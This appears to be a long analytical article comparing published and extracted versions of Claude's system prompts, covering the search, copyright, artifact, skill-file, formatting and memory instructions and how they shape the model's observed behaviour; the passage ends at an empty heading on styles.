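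Another rule requires Claude to search before it answers a question about a game, film, book, product or sports event it doesn't recognise. Anthropic reasons that an unfamiliar capitalised word is almost certainly a name that became known after Claude's training. The rule extends to opinions, since Claude can't judge whether a film is worth watching without knowing what it is. An experiment on how often Claude invents facts about new products could give very different results with and without this rule.

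The Fable 5 block still had numeric targets: one call for a single fact, 3 to 5 for a medium task, and 5 to 10 for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced them with a rule to use as many calls as a good answer needs and no more. Breunig suspects Claude had followed the suggested numbers too literally. He connects this with complaints from users that their saved instructions for recurring tasks produced worse results with the newer models. One reviewer got much better slides after deleting a good part of his instructions. Breunig also thinks Anthropic may have trained Claude to choose the number of calls, which would have made the targets unnecessary. Anthropic hasn't explained the change.

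Breunig's quotation of the old paragraph also matches the one in the Fable 5 copy from gsans, except that it lacks a sentence instructing Claude to suggest the Research feature for tasks that need 20 or more calls. Different settings on the two accounts would explain the missing sentence, and the match in the rest of the paragraph makes both Fable 5 copies more credible.

The block also covers how Claude should treat search results. Claude should prefer company blogs, scientific papers and government sites to aggregators, and skip forums unless they are particularly relevant. It should generally believe even surprising results, such as reports of an unexpected death, but be more sceptical about conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and product recommendations, where inaccurate pages can rank highly. A study of which sources Claude trusts would partly measure the effect of these instructions.

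### Quotations, summaries and fair use

The copyright rules are the most emphatic part of the block. The Claude 4 copy limits Claude to one quotation per response, of fewer than 15 words. The Fable 5 copy allows one quotation of that length per source, so a response using six sources could quote up to 84 words instead of 14. Claude would probably quote much less in practice, because Anthropic tells it to paraphrase by default.

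The Fable 5 copy states the 15-word limit in seven places, including a checklist for Claude to use before it answers. Copyright takes precedence over the user's wishes and over helpfulness, and only safety ranks higher.

Claude also must not write a summary of 30 words or more that could replace the original, which the instructions call a "displacive" summary. The Fable 5 copy adds that Claude must not follow an article's structure point by point or imitate its headings. Removing the quotation marks from a copied sentence doesn't turn it into a summary. If a user asks for whole paragraphs of an article, Claude should give the main point in two or three sentences. Three sentences usually have more than 30 words, so the two limits are compatible only if such a short summary doesn't count as replacing the article.

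Users could easily mistake these limits for a trait of the model. If search is on and Claude gives three sentences when asked for a thorough summary of a news article, the search instructions are at least as likely a cause as laziness or training to be brief.

One example in the Fable 5 copy shows how the rules work together. A user asks Claude to find a recent article on fisheries and read out the first two paragraphs about ocean warming. Claude searches, quotes four words about the speed of the change, and paraphrases the rest. It then says it can't reproduce full paragraphs and refers the user to the article.

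The fair use rules govern what Claude says about its own conduct. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's consent. If a user asks whether a quotation or summary is fair use, Claude gives a general definition and says that it can't decide the question. It must not apologise for copyright infringement, even if the user accuses it, because it is not a lawyer. In the Claude 4 copy, it must not admit to infringement either. Anthropic has therefore partly scripted the answer a researcher would get by asking Claude to assess its own use of sources.

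### The "Let It Go" example

Song lyrics get the strictest treatment. The Claude 4 copy tells Claude not to reproduce them in any form, exact, approximate or encoded, even if they appear in the search results and even inside an artifact. The rule is older than Claude 4, since HOLO's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM* (2025) mentioned a ban on quoting lyrics on 8 May 2025, about two weeks before the Claude 4 prompt appeared.

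Anthropic illustrates the ban with an example in which a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go", from the Disney film *Frozen*, in an artifact about ice and princesses for a daughter's birthday party. Claude declines to reproduce the lyrics because the song is copyrighted. In the version that Willison quotes, it then offers an original poem about an ice princess or a themed artifact to which the parent can add their own text.

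The parent asks for a verse, a decorated page, and a theme. Claude refuses only the verse and offers to do the rest. The parent's purpose is harmless, and Claude doesn't suggest otherwise. Claude also doesn't need to search for the lyrics, because it very probably saw them in training, yet its refusal depends on a rule in the search instructions.

The example is almost the same in the Fable 5 copy, more than a year later, except that Claude no longer offers the customisable artifact. The ban in that copy covers lyrics, poems and haikus, because even a very short work is a complete work. The Claude 4 copy already banned haikus. Anthropic also tells Claude never to mention copyright unprompted, but in the example Claude mentions it to a parent who hadn't brought it up. This may be an oversight, or Anthropic may not count explaining a refusal as unprompted.

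The published Fable 5 prompt contains nothing about lyrics, poems, quotations or copyright. The closest it comes is naming the intellectual property reminder, whose text is unpublished. With search on, Claude was explicitly instructed to refuse the verse, but a reader of the published prompt would have found no reason for the refusal.

That doesn't prove that the search block causes the refusal. Anthropic may also have trained Claude to refuse lyrics, and the intellectual property reminder could make it refuse too, even without the block. A researcher could test this by sending the parent's request through the API many times with the search block and many times without it. Willison's article includes the text of the example but doesn't make this comparison.

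### Harmful sources and citations

The block also contains safety rules. In the Fable 5 copy, Claude must not search for or cite sources that promote hatred, racism or violence, and must ignore any that appear in the results. It must not help users find extremist messaging platforms, even if they say they have a legitimate reason. The ban on harmful material includes archived copies. If a request has a clearly harmful purpose, Claude must explain its limits instead of searching.

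Anthropic's broad definition of harmful content includes sources that help with stalking, enable misinformation, give dangerous medical details or instruct AI models to bypass their rules. Read literally, the last item would cover many pages about jailbreaks, which a safety researcher might well ask Claude to find. The block permits legitimate questions about security research and investigative journalism, but Anthropic gives Claude no test for recognising them. If a historian asks for an extremist group's founding text, Claude's response could depend on whether it gives more weight to the restriction or the exception.

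None of this is in the published Fable 5 prompt, where Anthropic tells Claude that it can discuss virtually any topic factually. Claude might discuss an extremist text in detail with or without the search block, but with the block it might refuse to link to the text. A test of refusals would have to count discussing a text and linking to it as separate behaviours.

Image search has its own list of forbidden subjects, including copyrighted characters, celebrities, film posters and professional sports. Claude may look for a painting only as part of a larger scene, such as the museum room where it hangs. If a user asks Claude to identify a person in a picture, Claude must not include any name in its search. These rules would make Claude seem much more cautious about pictures than about text.

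The citation rules require Claude to put a tag around every specific claim from the search results. The tag contains the number of the document and the numbers of the sentences that support the claim, and Claude should list as few sentences as possible. If the results don't contain the answer, Claude should say so and cite nothing.

One citation rule contradicts the fisheries example. Anthropic tells Claude to put claims inside citation tags in its own words, even short phrases. Its example of a mistake is a five-word phrase from a review, in quotation marks inside a tag. Yet in the fisheries example, which Anthropic marks as correct, Claude puts a four-word quotation inside a tag. The two passages probably have different histories, and nobody seems to have reconciled them. The prompt therefore gives Claude grounds both to quote a source and to avoid quoting it.

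### How the lyrics ban entered the published prompt

Anthropic added a ban on lyrics to the published core prompt with Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026, nearly sixteen months after HOLO reported one in the unpublished text. The published version is for chats with search off, so besides revealing an existing rule, the change introduced a ban in at least some chats where the Fable 5 core had none.

The new rule allows lyrics and poems first published before 1929, such as an ode by Keats, while the older Fable 5 search block has no exception for old works. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, whatever the user says, and decline if it is unsure. It must also refuse if the user pastes in lines one at a time and claims to have written them. After one refusal, it must refuse reworded versions of the request for the rest of the chat.

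The new rule also covers passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". If Fable 5.1 keeps the search block's allowance of one short quotation per source, Claude now has two slightly conflicting rules for quoting articles.

At the same time, the published prompt gained a second ban, on drawing known characters. It applies to anything Claude draws with code, including pictures made from typed text. Changing a character's pose, colours or style doesn't make the drawing acceptable, and Claude must judge the finished picture even if the user never names the character. Claude also may not reproduce specific artworks, book covers, posters or logos.

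In Anthropic's main example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The parent doesn't name Sonic, but Claude recognises him from the description. Claude declines in one sentence and doesn't list the features that identified him, because a list would help someone draw a disguised version. It draws an axolotl instead, which resembles Sonic only in being fast. In a second example, a user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude offers to make an original cover in a similar spirit or to discuss the design, and asks what title the user would like.

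In both the hedgehog and "Let It Go" examples, a parent wants something for a child's birthday, and Claude refuses to provide the protected part and offers an original substitute. Willison, whose own hedgehog request got nearly the same answer, wondered whether Fable 5.1 would mention axolotls slightly more often with the example in its prompt. If it does, a researcher who didn't know about the example might wrongly report that the model acquired this preference in training.

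Willison doubts that the timing of the lyrics ban was a coincidence, though Anthropic hasn't given a reason for it. News had come out only days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training its models on databases of song lyrics. The lawsuit might explain why the ban became stricter and moved into the core, but not why Anthropic first banned lyrics, because the unpublished ban is much older. The timing could still be a coincidence, because Anthropic made the change along with a new model, whose release date it may have chosen for other reasons.

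If the April copy in *Claude Opus 4.7* is accurate, Anthropic had a rule about drawings for one tool more than four months before it published the general ban. The copy lists things that Claude must not depict with its tool for visuals in the chat, including copyrighted characters, song lyrics, sheet music and reproductions of existing artworks. The published text can mislead even a careful reader about when such rules began. Willison supposed that Anthropic hadn't worried about drawings before because it doesn't offer a specialised image generator, and he thought Claude's drawings might only now have become good enough to cause trouble.

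Suppose a researcher had tested Claude on lyrics in the app in July 2026. Nothing in the published Fable 5 prompt would have explained a refusal, so the researcher would have attributed it to training. With search off, that would have been reasonable, although the intellectual property reminder could also have caused the refusal. With search on, the researcher would have missed an explicit instruction. By September, that instruction was on Anthropic's website, so the same test would have led to a different conclusion even if Claude's behaviour hadn't changed.

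### How turning on search changes the core text

Turning on search also replaces parts of the core prompt, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that chats with search use other versions of it. Fable 5's published prompt and the copy from gsans both date from 9 June 2026, so the two can be compared within a single model.

| What the user asks or says | Published prompt, search off | Extracted copy, search on |
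|---|---|---|
| How do I do something in the app? | Claude says it doesn't know and points to the support site | Claude says it needs to search, reads Anthropic's documentation and answers |
| Who holds this office now? | Claude gives its latest information, warns that it may be outdated and points to web search | Claude searches before answering, without asking |
| The user mentions an event after January 2026 | Claude neither confirms nor denies it if it can't verify it | Claude searches to find out |
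| Are there adverts in Claude? | No instruction | Claude reads Anthropic's policy online before answering |

The difference over documentation, seen earlier between models, therefore also exists within a single model. The other Fable 5 copy has the instruction to search the documentation in the same words. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, the copies for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have it too, so it isn't unique to Fable 5.

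Someone reconstructing Claude's behavior from the published prompt would expect it to be less informed and more hesitant than many users find it. In that prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to point out wherever its knowledge could be out of date, but in the search block Anthropic calls remarks about the knowledge cutoff "unnecessary and annoying". A study of how often Claude admits uncertainty could get nearly opposite results depending on which text it used.

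It is harder to explain why the published prompt omits the passage on adverts. In the search-on copy, Anthropic tells Claude that its products carry no advertising, and that Claude should say "Claude products are ad-free" and not "Claude is ad-free", because other companies can build on the model and show adverts. Most of this doesn't depend on a search, but the passage's last sentence tells Claude to read the policy online first, which may be why Anthropic left the whole passage out.

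These differences also help explain why extracted copies don't match the published prompts exactly. Turning on search removes about 110 words of the published Fable 5 text on products and about 90 on events after the cutoff, so roughly 200 of the published five-word sequences no longer appear. Patsakis and colleagues measured a containment of 88% for Fable 5, which means about 320 of the published sequences were missing from their copy. If that copy came from a chat with search on, the search setting alone would account for more than 60% of the missing sequences.

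Anthropic may not always have kept separate versions of the core prompt. The Claude 4 copy from May 2025 included the search block, but according to Willison it began with the same material as the published prompt. The published prompt told Claude to answer product questions by saying that it didn't know. If the copy had the same sentence, Claude could search the web but was instructed not to answer such questions. By March 2026, the copy for Sonnet 4.6 told Claude to search the documentation, so Anthropic probably split the core into separate versions between those dates.

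In some places, Anthropic writes one passage that applies whether or not Claude can search. Willison quotes a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about a suspension connected with export controls. Claude should check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. But in the published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude in one paragraph that it can search the documentation for Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack, and in the next that it has no access to documentation. The first instruction makes sense only with search on, so Anthropic may have copied it from an unpublished version.

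## Artifact, file and code execution instructions and the form of Claude's answers

In the chat app, Claude has to choose where an answer goes before it chooses how to format it. It can reply in the chat, open an artifact in the side panel, provide a downloadable file, or place a diagram or chart between the paragraphs of its reply. In the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic gives detailed rules on headings and bullet points but none on where an answer should go. Artifacts and file creation appear there only as settings the user can change.

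Anthropic gave code snippets in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, as an example of what the system prompt encourages on an earlier version of its index page. The published Fable 5 prompt has no such rule, and an extracted copy of the same model's prompt requires Claude to put any code of more than ten lines into a file.

### Chat, file, artifact or inline visual

*Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)*, the user's copy of the Fable 5 prompt from 9 June, has the fullest set of rules for 2026. The user shortened some passages, so the thresholds and examples matter more than the exact wording.

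| Where the answer appears | What Anthropic sends there |
|---|---|
| Chat text | Summaries, outlines, strategies, brainstorms and explanations; code of up to 20 lines; lists and tables of any length |
| File | Reports, articles, stories and social posts; presentations; changes to an uploaded file; anything the user wants to save or download; more than 10 lines of code |
| Artifact | Code of more than 20 lines; standalone text of more than 20 lines or 1,500 characters; interactive or visual work |
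| Inline visual | Requests to show, draw, chart or diagram something; explanations that depend on shape, sequence or structure |

Whether Claude should put text in a file depends mainly on whether the user will take it elsewhere. Anthropic tells Claude that neither length nor a casual tone changes this, so a three-line social post goes in a file, while a long explanation of how mortgages work stays in the chat. Claude should make a Word document only if the user asks for one or clearly needs something formal, such as a report for a client. Word files take far more time and tokens, so when in doubt Claude should use Markdown or reply in the chat.

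Claude follows a separate sequence of checks for visuals. It first decides whether the request needs one. If it does, and the user has connected an outside app that makes that kind of visual, Claude uses the app. Otherwise, if the user asked for a file, Claude makes a file. If neither applies, it uses the Visualizer, Anthropic's tool for drawing inside the chat. Claude must not tell the user about these steps.

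Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the form of Claude's answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how two newspapers covered a Federal Reserve decision, and Claude searches the web and answers in the chat, without a file or report-style headings. But the phrase "comparison table of REST vs GraphQL" (two ways for programs to exchange data) counts as a request to draw the table. Someone who varied the wording of prompts to see how Claude formats comparisons would partly be testing these rules.

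Changes to the triggers since Claude 4 are harder to identify, because Willison's article of May 2025 describes what an artifact could contain and how Claude should design it but quotes no rule on when to make one. The mechanism has clearly changed. Claude 4 wrote an artifact inside its reply, between special tags that gave its type. In the Fable 5 copy, an artifact is a file that Claude writes with the create_file tool, and Claude must never put the old tags in a reply. An experiment that gave a newer model the 2025 instructions would have it use a format that Anthropic has since forbidden.

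Under the new definition in the Fable 5 copy, an artifact depends on a file tool, but users can switch artifacts and file creation on and off separately. Anthropic may use a different set of instructions when only artifacts are on.

### What artifacts can contain

Willison lists three artifact types that Claude 4 could use besides ordinary web pages: SVG images (made of drawing commands), Mermaid diagrams (which the app draws from a short text description), and React components (the building blocks of many interactive websites). The Fable 5 copy has all of these plus Markdown and PDF.

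Both copies list the same 14 software libraries, including D3 for charts, SheetJS for spreadsheets and Tone for sound, except that one has a newer version of an icon library. The lists give Claude facts it couldn't reliably get from training. For example, artifacts use release 128 of Three.js, a 3D graphics library that had no command for drawing capsules until release 142. Claude has probably seen code that uses this command, so without a warning it might write a program that fails in the app.

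The Claude 4 copy also ruled out every other library. This was wrong for Pyodide, which Willison had seen on the list of permitted sources that Claude.ai sends to the browser. Claude 4 might therefore have told a user who asked for an artifact running Python that this was impossible. Someone testing Claude's knowledge of its own abilities could have blamed the model for Anthropic's mistake. The Fable 5 copy still doesn't list Pyodide, but it omits the claim that no other library works.

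Anthropic bans artifacts from using browser storage, where a website can keep data on the user's computer between visits. The ban exists because artifacts run in a sandboxed frame, a part of the page that the browser isolates from the rest of the site. Anthropic tells Claude that programs relying on storage will fail there. In May 2025, the only alternative was to keep data in memory, so a to-do list would lose its entries when the user closed it. Because of such restrictions, Willison often copies Claude's code to his own website.

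By June 2026, Anthropic had added a substitute called window.storage, which lets an artifact keep data between sessions. Each stored value can be up to 5 megabytes. The data can be private or shared, and Claude must warn people that others can see shared data. But the prompt still contained the old ban. If a user explicitly asks for browser storage, Claude has to explain why it doesn't work and offer to keep the data in memory, with no mention of window.storage. A programmer who asks for "localStorage" by name may therefore get a worse offer than someone who just asks for a list that remembers its entries.

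Artifacts can also send their own requests to Claude, which lets a user build a small chatbot or quiz. According to the Fable 5 copy, these requests must go to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, with at most 1,000 tokens per reply. A chatbot that Fable 5 builds this way therefore runs on Sonnet 4, so its answers aren't evidence of how Fable 5 behaves.

The design instructions for Claude 4 were much more about taste. For landing pages and other promotional sites, Claude was to aim for a "wow factor", ask itself whether the page would make someone stop scrolling, and prefer vibrant colours to muted ones and expressive type to conservative type. The copy reads "Static designs should be the exception, not the rule", and Anthropic suggested dark modes, gradients, small animations and glass-like effects. For games and simulations, smooth performance and clear controls mattered more than decoration.

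In the app's system prompt for Claude 4, Anthropic directly told the model to use gradients and movement in web pages. Training could have produced the same style, so a researcher who collected a hundred of these pages might have attributed it to the model itself. The artifact section of the Fable 5 copy has no such passage. Anthropic tells Claude to open a file named frontend-design before making a web page. The old advice may have moved there, or Anthropic may have dropped it.

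### The sandbox and the skill files

When code execution is on, Claude can use a sandbox, a Linux computer separate from the user's own, to run commands, write programs, and open files the user has uploaded. The Fable 5 copy describes three folders on this computer. Uploads arrive in one, Claude works in a second that the user can't see, and finished files go into a third. Claude must then call the present_files tool, or the user won't be able to open the finished files.

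Anthropic instructs Claude to write a short file in one step. For a file of more than 100 lines, Claude should start with an outline, add the sections, review the result and copy the final version to the output folder. In the chat, it should give a brief summary and avoid a long explanation after the link. Anthropic also reminds Claude to create the file when the user asks for one and not just display the text, probably because some earlier model only displayed it.

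Programs in the sandbox have limited internet access. The Fable 5 copy mostly permits sites for downloading software, such as GitHub and the main Python and JavaScript package collections. Claude could install a charting library but couldn't use a program to collect prices from a shop's website. The user can change the network settings, so the list of permitted sites may differ between accounts.

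Before Claude creates any file or runs any code, it must read the relevant skill files. A skill is a folder of advice on one type of task, with the main instructions in a file named SKILL.md. Skills cover Word documents, spreadsheets and slides, among others. Anthropic says the skills contain what it learned by trial and error, including sandbox limits that weren't in Claude's training data.

The rule became stricter during 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of an extracted prompt dated 17 February, describes an instruction for Claude to begin by deciding which skills, if any, are relevant. In one example, a user asks for a slide on each month of pregnancy, and Claude immediately opens the PowerPoint skill. In the June copy for Fable 5, the check is mandatory and unconditional, and Claude is told not to stop at one file if several apply.

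Skills add more unpublished instructions, which even extracted prompts don't contain. The Fable 5 copy gives the skills' names and locations but not their text, which Claude sees only after opening the file. By the time Claude writes a presentation, it may have read thousands of words that are in neither the published prompt nor the extracted one. Estimates of the prompt's length based on extracted copies don't count these words.

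That user's session had nine skills from Anthropic: docx, pdf, pptx, xlsx, frontend-design, file-reading, pdf-reading, product-self-knowledge and skill-creator. The user had added two more, one of them also named frontend-design, and the copy has no rule for which takes priority. Anthropic's examples also direct Claude to a Markdown skill and a data-analysis skill, neither of which was available in the session. Either the examples are out of date or other accounts have more skills.

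Anthropic publishes the text of some skills in a GitHub repository, separate from the release notes. The sandbox stores Anthropic's own skills in a folder named "public", but some files in that folder may not be in the repository. A published skill could also differ from the version in the app.

Outsiders could check this part of the unpublished text exactly. According to the Fable 5 copy, Claude can't edit the skill folders but may copy files out of them. A user could ask Claude to copy a SKILL.md file to the output folder, and could then compare that copy with the version on GitHub. The computer would make the copy, so Claude couldn't misremember or invent any wording. Claude might refuse, but if it agreed, the copy would be as reliable as the Claude Code prompt that researchers took from the software package.

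More instructions don't always produce better files. Breunig writes that Anthropic advises people to simplify their skills drastically for Fable, or to remove them. The reviewer who got better slides by cutting his instructions had been using his own PowerPoint skill. This doesn't show that Anthropic's skills make Claude worse, but they could raise or lower the quality of slides, so a comparison between the app and the API would need the same skill files on both sides.

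### The published rules on lists and bullets

The formatting rules are in the published prompt, so their history is much easier to follow. In the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, Anthropic told Claude to write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list. The Opus 4.5 prompt limited lists to answers where the user requested them or the content made them essential. Anthropic kept nearly the same rules for Fable 5 in June 2026, then relaxed them in the prompt for Fable 5.1.

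| Situation | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in general | Only if the user asks or they are essential for clarity | If the user asks or they help with clarity |
| Reports and explanations | Prose without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asks for a list or ranking | No separate rule |
| Length of a bullet point | At least one or two sentences | No minimum |
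| User asks for no formatting | No separate rule | Claude always complies |
| Friendly or emotional chats | Prose by default, as in any casual conversation | No formatting, because it would seem too formal |
| Refusals | No bullet points | No bullet points |

Breunig thinks the old rules made Claude's writing worse. He complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack short, abrupt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets. He blames this partly on Anthropic discouraging bullets without explaining why.

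The explanation is plausible for Fable 5 but weaker for Opus 5. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November has only one sentence on lists, the same relaxed rule as in Fable 5.1's. None of the passages Anthropic later added to that prompt concerns lists, so the sentence was probably there before Breunig wrote his article in September. If Opus 5 had the same fault without the strict rule, training is the likelier cause. The later paragraph against mannered prose, which tells Claude to prefer short, direct sentences to compressed or clever ones, suggests that Anthropic wasn't happy with the style either.

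Fable 5.1 also has rules on brevity that Fable 5 lacked. Claude should keep its answers concise and give only a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they want more depth. It can spread a long answer over several turns. In *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, the Opus 4.8 copy already includes the instruction to be concise and the rule that Claude must drop formatting on request, while Fable 5 has neither. Both rules returned in Fable 5.1, so comparing it only with Fable 5 would make them look new.

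Fable 5's formatting rules seem to be the same in the published prompt and in the unpublished core that Anthropic uses when web search is on. The passage on lists, for example, is identical in the published prompt and in the user's copy from a chat with search on. Someone studying how Fable 5 uses bullet points in ordinary chat replies can therefore get the relevant core rules from Anthropic's website, although the file instructions determine which answers stay in the chat.

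### One request with and without the file instructions

Suppose a user with web search off asks Fable 5 for a two-page report comparing three electric bicycles. The following outcomes are predictions from the instructions, not test results.

With only the published core prompt, Claude would write the two-page report in the chat, at about 900 words. The user asked for a report, not a list or ranking, so Claude should use prose without bullets. It might include a few headings, since the rule is only against using too many. It would also warn that its information on prices and models could be out of date.

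With the file instructions, Claude would first look through its skills. Anthropic associates reports with the docx skill, so Claude would probably open that skill's file, even though the default format for a report is Markdown or HTML. When it then chose a format, a request for two pages would favour Word, because Markdown files don't have pages and the request might suggest a formal document. Claude would save the report, call present_files and write a sentence or two in the chat.

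The report itself should still be in prose, because the published rule for Fable 5 covers documents as well as chat replies. But the docx skill might recommend tables or headings, and Claude would have read it just before writing. The skill could weaken the rule's effect without directly contradicting it.

A researcher who counted only the words in the chat would find about 900 in the first case and perhaps 50 in the second. Claude would seem far less thorough in the second case, when it had only put its answer in a file. An automatic grader that couldn't open files might mark that answer as a failure. The prediction would be wrong if Claude usually ignored the file rules for short reports, and a few dozen attempts in the app would show whether it does.

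The wording of the request also matters. If the user wrote "Compare these three electric bicycles", Claude would probably answer in the chat, as in the newspaper example. If they asked for "a comparison table of three electric bicycles", Claude might draw one with the Visualizer. With Fable 5.1, even the version written without file instructions could include bullets, because the rule about prose in reports is gone.

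### Instructions that point in opposite directions

Long prompts often contain instructions that seem to conflict. Patsakis and colleagues searched their corpus of 407 prompts for opposed pairs of instructions. Of these files, 286 (70%) had language asking for both brevity and thoroughness, and 116 (29%) combined a ban on lists with a requirement for lists, tables or Markdown. In addition, 85 files had instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. The researchers point out that these matches don't prove a contradiction.

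One reason is that the two instructions may apply to different situations. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude may use lists when they help with clarity but never when it declines a request. A search for opposed phrases could flag that pair, but Claude can follow both rules. The brevity rule combines a default and an exception in one sentence, so Claude gives a short summary unless asked for a detailed one.

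Another reason is that common phrases often end up in the same file by chance. If language about brevity and language about thoroughness each appeared in 84% of the files, and the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 71%, close to the 70% the study found. The study doesn't report how common each type of language is on its own, so the 70% can't show that developers tend to combine them. Longer prompts also have more room for both. The search used fixed word patterns, which can count a permission as a requirement and miss a contradiction in unusual wording.

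Two instructions conflict only if they apply to the same request, can't both be followed, and come with no indication of which takes priority. The Fable 5 copy seems to have several such conflicts. Claude must put code of more than 10 lines in a file, but it mustn't use an artifact for code of 20 lines or fewer. The copy defines an artifact as a file that Claude writes with create_file, so both rules apply to a new 15-line script. Similarly, Claude must save a story as a file however short it is, but it mustn't use an artifact for short creative writing.

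The file instructions also conflict with the search instructions. In one file example, a user asks for the top video game companies by net worth, and Claude is supposed to answer without tools. Under the search instructions, Claude must look up facts that may have changed, and company valuations change daily. Each instruction makes sense within its own block, so if different teams at Anthropic write the blocks, they could easily miss a conflict like this. The copy doesn't show who wrote them.

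The user condensed the copy, so the full prompt may contain a phrase that resolves some of these cases. A researcher could easily test the 15-line script case by asking for one a hundred times in the app and recording how often Claude creates a file. If the results were mixed, repeating the request through the API with one of the two rules removed would show whether the conflict was the cause.

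## Memory, style and conversation-ending instructions and Claude's persona

The full prompt affects Claude's persona as well as the form of its answers. Persona here means the stable manner and self-description that users see, such as how warm Claude is, when it disagrees, how it responds to insults and what it says about itself.

The published core prompt sets much of Claude's persona. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to be warm and kind and not to assume the worst about a person's judgement or abilities. Claude should still push back when it disagrees, with the person's interests in mind. It should swear only if the user asks or swears a lot. It should admit and fix its mistakes without grovelling. It needn't apologise to someone who is needlessly rude, and if someone is abusive, it should stay focused on the problem and not become more and more submissive.

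Some persona changes are therefore easy to trace. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking, and not to keep repeating that it was willing to talk. Anthropic removed these rules from the Fable 5.1 prompt, although Claude still mustn't try to keep someone who is ready to leave. Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion. He thinks the old rules at best ended conversations too abruptly and at worst reduced use of the product.

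The Opus 4.8 copy in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* has a rule that Claude must not attribute its behaviour to its system prompt. Anthropic's reasons are that users can't see the prompt and that such remarks replace Claude's actual reasoning with an appeal to hidden rules. The copy also bans pet names such as "sweetheart" unless the user asks for them. If someone asked this model why it never used pet names, it would have to present an instruction as its own preference. The Fable 5 copy has neither rule.

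### What Claude remembers

Claude can draw on earlier chats by searching them, which was the first method introduced, or by reading stored notes. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan said that the search feature wasn't persistent memory and that Claude wouldn't build a profile of the user. Similarly, Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products, found that Claude began every conversation with a blank slate in the system he examined, as Willison reported.

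According to the *Release notes* for its apps, Anthropic released memory to Team accounts on 11 September 2025, to other paying customers over the following weeks, and to free users on 2 March 2026. The app wrote a summary of the user's chats, updated it daily and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project (a workspace with its own chats and files). On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations.

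Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says these entries cover the user's job and projects, the people and places in their life, their technical preferences, and how they like to communicate. Communication preferences matter most for Claude's persona. If a user tells Claude to stop cushioning its criticism, Claude may save the remark and be blunter in later chats. Claude's manner would then differ between this user and others, but the saved remark would not appear in the published prompt or in a copy extracted from another account.

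The official pages give less detail on how Claude may refer to what it knows. A search of past chats shows up in the conversation as a tool call, and citations link to the original chats. Claude also has to tell the user when it can't save something. The unpublished block presumably covers more, such as whether Claude may open with "As you told me last week", but the outline in *Tag Structure* gives only the block's name, memory_system.

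Whether Claude says "I don't have access to that" depends partly on the prompt. The 9 November entry of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) also includes the rule about calling tool_search before denying a capability, and applies it to memory. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has no such rule, so unless an unpublished block contains one, the newer model could deny having a memory that a search would have found.

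### The list of sensitive information

By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity as examples. Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to turn on a setting that lets Claude save such topics, and Claude shows a notice each time it saves one. Some information stays out of memory whatever the user chooses, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. The help page also lists financial account numbers.

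Apart from account numbers, money is missing from these official lists. It does appear in the extracted prompts that Breunig compared. The Fable 5 copy has a single line on finances, covering income, net worth, balances, debts, credit scores and financial hardship. The Fable 5.1 copy draws the line much more finely:

| Claude treats as sensitive | Claude may store |
|---|---|
| Salary and other income, including invoices for the user's own work | How often the user is paid |
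| Account balances and the amount saved so far toward a goal | The savings goal itself, and which bank the user has |
| Debts, credit scores, net worth and financial hardship | The amounts of rent, mortgage, car and loan payments |
| | Prices, bills and budgets |

Suppose a freelance translator mentions that she invoiced €3,000 this month, pays €900 in rent, and has saved €2,500 toward a €10,000 van. With sensitive topics off, Fable 5.1 could store her rent and the price of the van in memory, but not the amount she invoiced or saved. A week later, it might bring up the van unprompted and then have to ask how much she had saved. She could reasonably think Claude was being careless, even though it was following its instructions.

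Under the older wording, Claude would have had to decide whether rent was a financial detail, and might have decided differently in different chats. Breunig takes the longer definition as a sign that people often use Claude for such tasks and that the shorter one caused enough trouble to need rewriting. The new memory system may also be part of the reason, because Claude now has to make these decisions during a conversation.

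### Why one model can seem familiar or forgetful

The user's plan and settings determine how much information Claude has about them at the start of a chat. Memory is on by default for individual users but off for Team and Enterprise accounts until an owner turns it on. Free users have memory, but Claude can't search their past chats. It may therefore have a user's occupation in memory but be unable to find a recipe it gave them in an earlier chat.

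Each project has its own memory, so what a user tells Claude in a project won't be in its memory in an ordinary chat. Nothing from an incognito chat goes into memory. Under the current system, a user who deletes a conversation has to delete the memories Claude formed from it separately, whereas with the old daily summary, deleting the conversation was enough.

All this can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and still offers it to people who prefer it. In June, a subscriber might have waited up to a day for Claude to learn of a new deadline, but in August Claude could have known by the next chat. A subscriber who used Opus 4.6 all summer might well have concluded that the model had become more attentive.

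Memory has a small but noticeable effect on Claude's use of names. The published prompt bars Fable 5.1 from using a name the person hasn't given, even if it could guess one from an email address. Claude can still use a name the person gave in an earlier chat if it saved that name. A tester with a new account would therefore find Claude more distant than a regular user would, even with the same model and published prompt.

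### Styles and user preferences

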